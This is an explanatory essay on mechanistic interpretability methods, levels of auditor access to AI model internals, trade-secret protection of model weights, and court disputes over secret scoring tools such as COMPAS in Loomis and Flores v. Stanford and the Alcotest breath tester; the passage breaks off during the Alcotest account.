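# Model weights, trade secrets and who can explain a deployed AI model from the inside

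## What a mechanistic explanation needs and who holds it

A mechanistic explanation of an AI model's output describes the computations inside the model that produced it. Researchers in the field, called mechanistic interpretability, test such an explanation by changing those computations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Most explanations of automated decisions instead describe how the output varies with the input, or consist of the reasons a language model gives when asked to justify itself. Both can be useful, but a model can reach the same answer through different internal computations, and neither kind of explanation identifies which ones it used.

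Explaining models from the inside now matters outside research because banks, employers, courts and public agencies use models to make or inform decisions about people. Such an organisation (the deployer) has often bought the model, or access to it, from the company that trained it (the developer). The person the decision is about (the affected person) will usually ask the deployer for reasons. If the developer keeps the model's internals to itself (a closed model), the deployer can send inputs and read outputs, but may know no more about the internals than the affected person does.

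### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic, and a very small one shows all the parts. Suppose a lender uses a network to score applicants on two inputs, years in the current job and number of missed payments, and lends to those who score 6 or more. The network has one hidden layer of two units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The score is a weighted sum of the two units' outputs. Here are two such networks.

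| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 1 × years + 0 × missed | 1 × years − 1 × missed |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0 × years + 1 × missed | 1 × years + 1 × missed |
| Score | 2 × unit 1 − 1 × unit 2 | 1.5 × unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2 |

For an applicant with three years in the job and one missed payment, network A computes hidden values of 3 and 1, and a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. For the same applicant, network B computes hidden values of 2 and 4, and a score of 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, and both networks refuse the loan.

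The weights are the six multipliers in each network. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every applicant. The activations are the hidden units' values, 3 and 1 in network A and 2 and 4 in network B, which exist only while the network is processing this applicant. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another moves slightly. In both networks, an extra year adds 2 points to this applicant's score and an extra missed payment takes off 1, so the gradients with respect to the inputs are the same. But the gradients with respect to the hidden units are 2 and −1 in network A, and 1.5 and 0.5 in network B.

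The two networks give the same result for every applicant who has at least as many years as missed payments, so someone who tested them only on such applicants could never tell them apart.

Trained networks differ in the same way. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer. A group qualified if replacing its values with those from another sequence switched the output more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The researchers also built a pair of networks whose outputs match so exactly, at the delay when they are read, that no number of input–output trials can tell the two apart. Recording a single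 internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

### Four methods and what they consume

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. To test whether network B tracks missed payments, a researcher could record its hidden values for a few hundred ordinary applicants and train a probe on them. The probe would succeed because half the difference between unit 2 and unit 1 is the number of missed payments, although neither unit holds that number alone. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat probing on its own as a source of hypotheses. They also recommend comparing the probe with one trained on random labels, since a flexible enough classifier will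 find patterns in noise.

Individual units in large models often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It takes the activations *h* at one place in the model, encodes them as a much longer list *z* in which only a few entries are non-zero, and rebuilds *h* from that list. Training minimises ‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where *D* is the decoder. The first term is the error in rebuilding *h*, and the second penalises the size of *z*, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. If this works, each entry of *z* (a "feature") stands for one concept that a person can name by looking at the text that activates it. But Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder, as many as 10 to 50% of the features almost never activate.

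Activation patching is the basic causal test. The researcher runs the model on a reference input and stores some of its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the input of interest, replaces the corresponding activations with the stored ones, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The difference between the normal and patched outputs measures what the replaced activations contributed.

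An attribution graph maps how a model got from one prompt to one output. The researcher first trains a stand-in that imitates some of the model's layers using sparse features much like an autoencoder's. Each feature that is active on the prompt becomes a node. The strength of a link from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by how much its output, carried forward through the model, pushes the second feature up. The raw graph is usually too large to read without heavy pruning. It also describes the stand-in, which only approximates the original, so researchers still need to test any claim drawn from the graph by intervening on the real model.

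| Method | What it reads | What it overwrites | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations at a chosen layer, for labelled inputs | Nothing | None |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one location, over a large body of text | Nothing in training; activations, to test whether a feature matters | None from the model |
| Activation patching | Activations from the reference run | Activations in the run of interest | None |
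| Attribution graph | Activations across the layers, over a large body of text, plus attention patterns on the prompt | Activations, to verify the graph | Through the model, for the prompt |

None of the four strictly requires the researcher to possess the weights. But someone must load the weights and run the model on a machine that lets the researcher read and overwrite the values computed between input and output.

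Patching is easy to do by hand on the two lenders' networks. The reference for the refused applicant is someone with the same three years and no missed payments, whom both networks score at 6 and accept. In network A, the reference activations are 3 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2. Changing the refused applicant's unit 2 activation from 1 to 0 raises the score from 5 to 6. Overwriting unit 1 changes nothing, because it is 3 in both runs. The missed payment therefore caused the refusal, and it affected the score only through unit 2.

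In network B the reference activations are 3 and 3. Overwriting unit 1 (2 becomes 3) gives 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5. Overwriting unit 2 (4 becomes 3) gives 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. So the missed payment took off 1.5 points through unit 1 and added 0.5 points through unit 2. Researchers often state such results as the share of the gap between the two runs that a patch closes. Patching unit 2 of network A closes the whole gap, so its share is 1. The shares in network B are 1.5 and −0.5. Barez and colleagues warn that values above 1 or below 0 occur in practice and complicate the analysis.

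Both networks would approve this applicant's loan without the missed payment. An auditor should still care about the difference between them, because network B contains a route through which missed payments raise the score. For someone with two years in the job and ten missed payments, network B's unit 1 drops to zero and its unit 2 is 12. The score is 6, so network B lends, while network A scores the same person at −6.

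Even with full access to a model's internals, researchers can reach more than one valid explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a network with two hidden layers of three units, trained to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). A search of the network found many sub-networks that each did the whole job alone, and several valid interpretations of any given one. Barez and colleagues estimate that in larger models a circuit (the set of connected components that researchers credit with a behaviour) typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in that behaviour. A developer could therefore offer an honest explanation that a second team, with the same access, would not have reached. Narrow claims have held up better when tested. In seven language models, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits by intervening on the models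 as they ran. Checking somebody else's explanation looks easier than producing one from scratch, but it requires the same kind of access.

### Degrees of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, adapted terms from software testing that later work has largely kept. Black-box access lets an outsider only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, or selected activations. White-box access gives full access to weights, activations and gradients, including the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. It is separate from the other three, since an auditor could have every weight and know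 nothing about the training data, or the reverse.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the leading models often get only the first of these, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added. None of the four methods can be used with that access. With grey-box access, an outsider can run a probe if the developer supplies activations from the right layer, but can do patching only if the developer also lets them change activations.

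An outsider can have white-box access to a model without receiving a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any process on the model indirectly, for instance through a programming interface, while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. They class this as very light grey-box access. But in their comparison it allows every technique that having the weights allows, except copying them, so for making or checking an explanation it may as well count as white-box. Structured access is the general name for arrangements in which vetted outsiders study a model under set conditions without the model being released.

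Even if the weights file stays with the developer, test results can leak information about its contents. Casper and colleagues think a small subset of the weights would reveal little, but products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities of output words can reveal a model's size and internal dimensions. Developers therefore have some legitimate reason to vet results before releasing them, and Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for adjudicating objections to particular requests. They also discuss having auditors write tests against a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or having auditors work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites.

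Under all of these arrangements, the model stays on the developer's machines, so an outside researcher relies on the developer to allow a repeat experiment and to confirm that the model is the same one. With a copy, the researcher could repeat the experiment a year later without anyone's permission and know that the model hadn't changed.

### Weights as trade secrets

Trade secrecy is the main legal ground for keeping weights private. Article 2(1) of Directive 2016/943 sets out the European test, which the Court of Justice of the European Union repeats in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment about an automated credit score. Information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep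 it secret.

American federal law is close to this. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paraphrases section 1839(3) of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Under it, jurors consider whether others who could profit from the information know it or could readily ascertain it "through proper means", and whether the owner took reasonable measures to protect it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the remaining element as economic value that comes from the public not knowing the information.

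A closed model's weights seem to pass the first part easily, since users can query the model without ever seeing them. An open-weight model's weights fail it because anyone may download them, no matter what the developer withholds about the training.

The test for value is what the secrecy is worth. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, gives a better argument for that value than the cost of training: a competitor that obtained the file could serve the model at negligible marginal cost, and the original provider would lose its advantage.

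Reasonable steps are mostly ordinary security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends "least privilege", which means giving people access to the weights only if they need it and only for as long as they do, with verified identities and a team that monitors how they use their access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) likewise suggests that owners may have to keep weights from some of their own staff. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), Camilla Hrdy's post on the law blog Written Description, says that courts defer a good deal to measures like these and to restrictive terms of use. It also suggests that if users can extract information by simple prompting, that information has arguably not had reasonable protection, which is more of a problem for a chatbot's hidden instructions than for its weights.

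Lawyers differ a little in how confident they are that weights can be trade secrets. Hrdy says they "potentially" can. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* says the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the American criteria, and that the hard question is whether a model's outputs can qualify. These are opinions, not rulings, but the second seems right for a well-guarded closed model.

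The legal alternatives to secrecy are weak. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably does not cover weights in most cases, because an automated process rather than a human author determines them. A patent requires publication. These limits help explain why developers guard weights so closely, since trade secret protection, unlike copyright, ends when a company publishes its weights. The same fear of disclosure makes claims of secrecy hard to test, and *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* observes that most companies simply assert trade secrecy, even over information that may not qualify.

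### Refusing disclosure and disclosing on terms

Passing the three-part test does not settle who may see the secret in a legal dispute. A party can cite trade secrecy to seek either a privilege or a protective order, which is probably why people confuse the two. A privilege is a right to withhold information from the proceeding. The standard example is what a client tells a lawyer in confidence, which the other side normally cannot get on any conditions. A protective order assumes that the information will be disclosed, but only to named people, for that case only, and with penalties for passing it on.

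Article 9 of the European directive illustrates how trade secrets can be disclosed under conditions. In proceedings over the misuse of trade secrets, courts must be able to restrict documents and hearings to a limited number of people, including at least one individual from each party and that party's lawyers. The public can receive a version of the judgment with the secrets removed. The duty of confidentiality continues after the case ends, unless the information turns out not to be a trade secret or becomes generally known. The Austrian data protection statute at issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was closer to a privilege, because as a rule it denied people access to their own data where access would compromise a business or trade secret.

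Outside court, contracts can protect confidential information as a protective order does in litigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and security testers on controlled terms, and argues that AI developers could give auditors model internals in the same way.

If a privilege covers the weights, only the developer can give a mechanistic explanation of the model, and nobody else can check it. If the weights are instead disclosed under a protective order, an outside expert can try to explain the model, provided the order also includes a way to run it.

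### Formula, code and weights

What the expert can do next depends on what the secret was. Suppose it was a short formula: score = 2 × years − missed payments, lend if the score is at least 6. An applicant given the formula and their own figures could redo the calculation, see that one missed payment made the difference, and dispute whether they missed it. Disclosure is then nearly an explanation, but it falls short when the formula is long. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely communicating a complex mathematical formula is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation for the person concerned.

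Programmers write ordinary source code to state what the machine should do in each case. An expert with the code and the inputs can follow a run line by line and find the rule, or the bug. A neural network's source code reveals much less. It sets out how many layers there are and in what order to multiply and add, so networks A and B could have identical source code.

Networks A and B differ only in their six weights. A person can work through the algebra by hand and find that network A's weights reduce to the one-line formula, while network B's reduce to the same formula for most applicants and to a worse one for the rest. The largest language model that He and colleagues audited has 7.6 billion parameters. Reading them at one a second would take about 240 years and teach the reader almost nothing, because a single weight has no meaning apart from the others and no algebra reduces them all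 to a one-line formula. An expert who receives that file has the raw material for an explanation but must still do the probing, patching and testing, which require computing power and skilled researchers that a disclosure order does not supply.

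## The COMPAS risk score in Wisconsin and New York

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that scores people in the American criminal justice system on how likely they are to reoffend. An assessor fills in a questionnaire using the person's criminal file and an interview, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe, the company that developed it, treats the calculation as a trade secret. Court papers from New York describe regression models behind two of the main scores, which normally means a formula that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. If so, COMPAS is much closer to the short lending formula than to a neural network, and an expert could explain a person's score with a calculator, given that person's answers and the weights, which have been difficult to get.

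### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

The best-known challenge to this secrecy is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. In 2013 the State charged Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its risk scales (pretrial, general and violent reoffending). The report also included a caution that risk scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor and the judge both cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment,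 and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

He could see much of what went into the scores. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, which included 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could not see how Northpointe weighed those answers or turned them into a score.

The officials who used COMPAS could not explain how it produced a score either. *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2016), filed by Loomis's lawyer, quoted the corrections department's manual, which warned assessors that their training had not covered how questions were weighted or how any one answer would affect the result. The two sides also disagreed about the inputs. David Thompson, a forensic psychologist who testified for Loomis, said the risk charts depended only on age at first offence, current age and criminal history.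 *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (Schimel and Remington, 2016), filed by the State's lawyers, called this incorrect. Citing a guide that Northpointe publishes, it added drug involvement and criminal associates for general reoffending, and problems with work or education for violent reoffending.

### Why the court rejected the claim

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His main argument about secrecy was that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, entitles a defendant to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score without seeing how it was calculated. Rosenberg (2015), in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, relied on two precedents. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that a judge had denied a defendant due process by basing a death sentence partly on a report the defence had not fully seen. In *State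 v. Skaff* (1989), a Wisconsin appeals court extended the principle to sentences other than death. Rosenberg compared COMPAS to a presentence report that shows the defendant the recommendation but none of the findings behind it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court called the analogy imperfect. Loomis had seen the scores and could dispute them by pointing to other facts about himself. He could also check the 21 answers. He and the judge had the same copy of the assessment, so the court saw nothing in it that the defence couldn't see.

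The point about the answers is fair but limited. Wrong inputs are one of the main ways a formula with known inputs can give a wrong result, and Loomis had a chance to catch them. The point about the shared copy is less reassuring, because it implies that the judge understood the score no better than Loomis did. Someone who can dispute only the final number has to argue that he seems less dangerous than an 8 or a 9, without knowing what produced that score.

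Schimel and Remington made a better argument for the State, that people can find out whether COMPAS works without seeing the formula. Reading the formula wouldn't show how well the scores predict reoffending, but researchers can measure this by following people after release and comparing their scores with what they went on to do. Studies of this kind had put COMPAS between 0.66 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At 0.70, a randomly chosen person who reoffended will have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't about seven times in ten.

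That is correct, and it also holds for much more complicated models. But a validation study measures how well scores predict outcomes across a population. It can't show whether the software scored Loomis properly, which of his answers mattered, or whether the formula used a factor that a court may not use. The validation evidence was also incomplete, because Wisconsin had not finished a study of its own population. The State also compared COMPAS to a psychiatrist who testifies about future dangerousness, because a defendant can't know exactly how the psychiatrist weighed each factor either, but a defence lawyer can at least ask the psychiatrist about it.

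The court had to rule on Loomis's gender claim without knowing how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that COMPAS counted being male against him, and Wisconsin law forbids sentencing on the basis of gender. The State replied that the corrections department used the same assessment for everyone and then compared each person with a reference group of their own gender. Adding points for being male would raise his score, while comparing him with other men would lower it. Suppose a man and a woman give identical answers and get the same raw total, which is higher than 65% of men's totals and 85% of women's. Ranked in tenths against their own gender, the man scores 7 and the woman scores 9. If the formula instead adds points for being male, the man scores higher than the woman. Anyone with the formula could have quickly checked whether being male had raised or lowered Loomis's score.

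The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the parties disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, since the method was proprietary, and it ruled without resolving that disagreement. It concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender.

It also mattered that the trial judge had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The State had conceded on appeal that he relied on the assessment, but the court found that he had given it "little or no weight". Chief Justice Roggensack wrote in a concurrence that judges may consider COMPAS, but that relying on it would violate due process. A defendant will have trouble telling whether a judge has considered the assessment or relied on it.

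### Did Loomis ask for the formula?

In *Loomis*, the defendant asked for a new sentencing without COMPAS and argued that judges should never consider its risk scores. The opinion doesn't mention a subpoena or motion for the weights, or any ruling that refused one, and neither does Rosenberg's reply brief. When the court wrote that the proprietary nature of COMPAS "has been invoked to prevent disclosure", it was describing Northpointe's general practice.

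There may have been a way to seek testimony about the weights, since the same corrections manual told staff to consult a supervisor if a court wanted to subpoena someone who could testify about them. Nobody seems to have tried this. The court therefore never had to consider whether Northpointe should show the formula to one defence expert under a protective order, and it did not hold that a defendant could never get it. A later defendant who asks for the formula will still have to deal with the court's reasoning that being able to check the answers and dispute the score was enough.

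### The warnings, and what happened next

The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS at sentencing only with limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must now carry written warnings that:

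- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and determines the scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the comparison is with a national sample, no validation study for Wisconsin is complete, and such tools need constant updating as populations change;
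- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Most of these warnings could help a judge decide how much to trust a score. The warning about secrecy is harder to act on, because a judge who learns that the weights are unknown has a reason to trust the score less but can't tell whether it is too high or too low, or by how much.

Justice Abrahamson joined the opinion but wrote separately, partly out of frustration. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file an amicus brief, as an outsider to the case, on the tool's history, accuracy and efficacy. The court refused without explanation, over her dissent. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. The brief might have cleared up the dispute over gender, though it probably would not have revealed the weights,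 which she noted the company does not disclose. She would also have required judges to state on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any such tool they considered.

Loomis then took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which asked the federal government for its views in March 2017. The government advised against hearing it. In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, Wall, Blanco and colleagues noted that they could not see Loomis's COMPAS report because state law kept it sealed. According to a summary by the Wisconsin State Public Defender, *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017), the government thought that risk assessments raised new constitutional questions that might deserve the Court's attention in a future case. It considered *Loomis* a poor case for addressing them because Wisconsin had approved COMPAS only for narrow purposes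 and the sentence would have been the same without it. The Court denied the petition on 26 June 2017, which left the constitutional question open because a denial is not a ruling on the merits.

### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Loomis did not dispute the answers in his assessment, except to tell the court that he had a job. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer in his own. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told his story in the Washington Monthly. Police had arrested Rodríguez at 16 for his part in an armed robbery in which an employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. The parole board turned him down in July 2016, and his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct was one of its significant concerns.

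New York's version of COMPAS took account of prison misconduct through the official disciplinary record and through question 19, which asked the evaluator whether the person appeared "to have notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had answered yes to that question.

He knew that the answer was wrong, but without the weights he had no direct way to tell whether the error affected his score. However, he had been in prison long enough to know men with similar backgrounds, and some of them showed him their own COMPAS reports. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 after an evaluator reassessed him and changed only his answer to question 19, from yes to no.

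This is an intervention on an input, done through people and paperwork rather than queries to a model. How much it proves depends on the form of the formula. Suppose the misconduct score is a weighted sum that the software then ranks in tenths against a reference group. Let *a* be the raw total where the lowest tenth ends and *b* the total where the eighth tenth begins. The reassessed man started at *b* or higher and finished at *a* or lower, so question 19 must be worth at least *b* − *a* points. It would count for the same number of points in Rodríguez's total, so his score should have dropped steeply too. But if the effect of question 19 depended on other answers, such as age, the reassessed man's result might not apply to Rodríguez. Rodríguez couldn't tell which kind of formula it was, and he didn't know *a* or *b*, which come from the reference group's data.

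He also had no explanation for why one evaluator's impression should outweigh ten clean years. He noticed that some men with recent violence on their records had low misconduct scores when their evaluators had ticked "no". That suggests the official record counted for much less than question 19, but it is a guess from a handful of reports. With the weights, he could have recalculated his own score with a "no" and directly compared the effects of question 19 and the official record.

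Even so, his evidence persuaded the prison's rehabilitation coordinator, who wrote to him in September 2016 that the answer should be changed, but nobody changed it. He filed a formal complaint, and in January 2017 he went back before the board with the same score. The board released him anyway, after a commissioner remarked on how young he had been at the time of the crime. By then the main obstacle was the lack of a working procedure for correcting the score, rather than secrecy, since he had already worked out what was wrong and an official had agreed with him.

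### Reconstructing COMPAS from outside

Researchers with more data have learned quite a lot about how COMPAS performs but much less about how it calculates scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Whoever is right, comparing scores with later arrests cannot show which inputs led to the errors.

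Justice Abrahamson cited work by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, who found that a model with only four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. This does not show that COMPAS works in a similar way, because two formulas can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about particular people, as the lending networks A and B did.

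Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the most direct attempts to uncover the COMPAS algorithm. She and her co-authors did not succeed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Flores v. Stanford*. Part of their approach was to look for bounds on how much COMPAS relies on different groups of inputs. Many formulas fit the same scores roughly equally well, and a researcher who can't tell which one is real can still look for the least and the most that any of them depends on age, for example.

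*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which Rudin wrote with Caroline Wang and Beau Coker, is one of the papers the court listed. They attempted a partial reconstruction of COMPAS and concluded that its scores did not seem to depend on age in the linear way the developer had described. This finding is useful for the question the New York prisoners later raised, but it is an inference from outputs. The company can always reply that outsiders lacked some inputs or guessed the wrong form for the model, and nobody without the formula can say who is right.

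The method is also weakest for unusual people, such as a man convicted of a serious crime at 13, because many formulas that fit most of the data will give different results for cases that rarely appear in it.

### *Flores v. Stanford*

L'Mani Delima and other New York prisoners serving life sentences for crimes they committed as juveniles sued the state's parole commissioners in 2018. They argued that the Constitution entitled them to a real chance of release based on maturity and rehabilitation, and that COMPAS sometimes counted their youth against them. Delima was 26, the parole board had refused him release three times, and he had a high score for risk of felony violence. New York's rules required the board to consider COMPAS scores and to give a reason specific to the prisoner for any refusal of release that departed from them.

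Northpointe's guide, as the Wisconsin lawyers summarised it, listed both age at assessment and age at first arrest as inputs to the violence scale. Delima's age at first arrest would stay the same as he got older. The documents Northpointe had already handed over confirmed that age was an input but did not reveal its weight.

The prisoners therefore asked for particular items, and in February 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Northpointe, which was not a party to the case, to produce them. The first was the regression models for two scales, general and violent reoffending. The second was the "norm group" data, records of offenders from several jurisdictions that Northpointe used to build the models and to convert raw results into the scores that people see. An expert with both could take Delima's answers, change his age and work out his new score.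 (Neither model was for the prison misconduct scale that had troubled Rodríguez, so the order would not have explained his.)

In exchange, Northpointe got a protective order that let only eight named lawyers read the material and barred anyone from filing it publicly. An expert could see it only if Northpointe agreed or the court overruled its objection. The lawyers had the models but could not understand them, so they asked for Rudin to be given access.

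Northpointe objected that giving Rudin its most proprietary information would threaten its existence, and accused her of a "vendetta". It could point to her public statement that Northpointe should go out of business. Magistrate Judge Judith McCarthy ruled on the objection in September 2021. Because trade secrets have no absolute privilege in federal civil cases, she balanced the prisoners' need for their chosen expert against the company's interest in secrecy.

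| Consideration | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Does the expert make competitive decisions, or do scientific research on the subject? | Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had no plans to. As an outside critic she did not control any rival's choices. |
| Could she disclose the material by accident? | Unlikely. It consisted of specific values, and she had sworn to obey the orders. |
| How much would excluding her hurt the prisoners? | A great deal. Their lawyers' own review was useless without technical help. |
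| Timing | The case had been pending for over three years, and a new expert would mean more delay. |
| Scope of the remedy | Extra restrictions would protect Northpointe without excluding her. |
| Could another expert do the job? | It was unclear whether anyone else combined her knowledge of machine learning and criminal justice. |

Northpointe might have done better on the first consideration. Rudin did not compete with the company in the ordinary sense, but she did scientific research on the subject and had been trying to uncover the formula she was now asking to read. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York gave more weight to the fact that she had no role at a competitor. It found her comments troubling, but reasoned that experts often hold strong views and that disliking a company is not evidence that someone will break a court order. It also thought she could keep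 arguing for transparency without drawing on anything she had read, since her argument was that the data should be public, whatever it contained. A leak would harm Northpointe financially, which an injunction or damages could usually remedy, and would badly damage Rudin's reputation.

She got access on strict terms. Northpointe would supply the material on paper, and she could not copy, scan or "manipulate" it, or discuss it with anyone outside the approved list. When the case ended, the lawyers would return the papers and she would destroy her notes. The terms also addressed the worry about her research by barring her from using what she learned in any other project.

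These terms suit a regression model, whose weights might fill a page or two that an expert can work through by hand. They are much less suitable for the norm group data. Rudin was supposed to help establish whether those records were a sound statistical basis for scoring people convicted as juveniles, but the order, read literally, would bar her from entering them into a computer to check. For a language model with billions of weights, the same terms would make access worthless, because the printout would fill millions of pages and no one could run the model from it.

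The order did not decide whether the models were trade secrets or whether COMPAS penalises youth. The prisoners had assumed in their written arguments that the models were trade secrets. They questioned this only at the hearing, where they said that Northpointe had already published the inputs to the scales, and the judge rejected that argument as too late. The litigation was still going more than a year later, when the court issued a further order in *Flores v. Stanford* on 2 February 2023. The protective orders kept the models and their contents out of public filings, so Rudin could not publish whatever she worked out about the weight of age. Rodríguez and others with COMPAS scores would be no closer to an explanation of their own scores.

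### Why New York got further than Wisconsin

The difference is partly procedural. Loomis was challenging a sentence he had already received. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, so he couldn't insist that COMPAS meet the standard for scientific testimony at a trial. He had to show that the secrecy made his sentence unconstitutional. The New York prisoners were in civil discovery, the stage before trial at which each side can demand relevant material from the other and from third parties. To get the models, they had to show that the models were relevant to their claim, a test federal courts read broadly, rather than prove that COMPAS was unconstitutional.

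The difference between what Loomis and the New York prisoners asked for probably mattered as much. Loomis's broadest argument would have barred every Wisconsin judge from considering a COMPAS risk score at sentencing, and the court was plainly reluctant to go that far with a tool the state had adopted for its whole corrections system. The New York prisoners asked for one expert to see two models and a dataset, with penalties for disclosure. Granting the request put no burden on the state and fairly little on Northpointe. The prisoners could also say precisely what they didn't know (the weight given to age) and why the documents they already had didn't answer it. Loomis had a similar question about gender, but Rosenberg told the court that the case was not about whether COMPAS was reliable or valid, which made it easier for the justices to treat the formula as unnecessary.

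Loomis might not have got the weights even if he had asked for them. Courts have often accepted that trade secrecy entitles a vendor to withhold its code from criminal defendants like him.

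## Court-ordered review of breath-test and DNA software

In a dispute over drink-driving tests, New Jersey's highest court made a vendor open its code to review. Breath testers and the DNA programs in later cases run on ordinary source code that an expert can read.

### The Alcotest

Draeger Safety Diagnostics makes the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester that police in 17 of New Jersey's 21 counties were using by 2008. A reading of 0.08% blood alcohol was enough to convict a driver without other evidence of drunkenness. Twenty drivers charged in Middlesex County challenged the machine, which led to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008). The court sent the question to a special master, the retired appeal judge Michael Patrick King, to hear evidence and report findings that the court could adopt or change.

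Draeger refused to show anyone its source code. King proposed a protective order and invited the company to join the case, but it declined. He went ahead without the code, heard four months of testimony, and reported in February 2007 that the Alcotest was reliable if the State made certain changes. Evan Levow, a defence lawyer, answered the claim that the code was proprietary by saying that "constitutional rights are not proprietary" (Insurance Journal, *N.J. Weighs Reliability of Drunk Driver Testing Machine*, 2007).

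King had relied on black-box testing, which checks the machine's readings of samples with a known alcohol content. The Supreme Court of New Jersey found considerable merit in this approach, since how a machine works may not matter much if it consistently reads known samples correctly. But the drivers' constitutional rights were at stake, and Draeger had by then asked to join the case after all, so the court ordered a review of the code. The remand order in *State v. Chun* limited the review to whether two versions of the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests.

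The court wanted both sides to agree on one independent software house, but they couldn't, and King told the court that he was not well equipped to choose one. Each side therefore hired and paid for its own reviewer. The reviewers reached different conclusions, and King heard ten more days of testimony.

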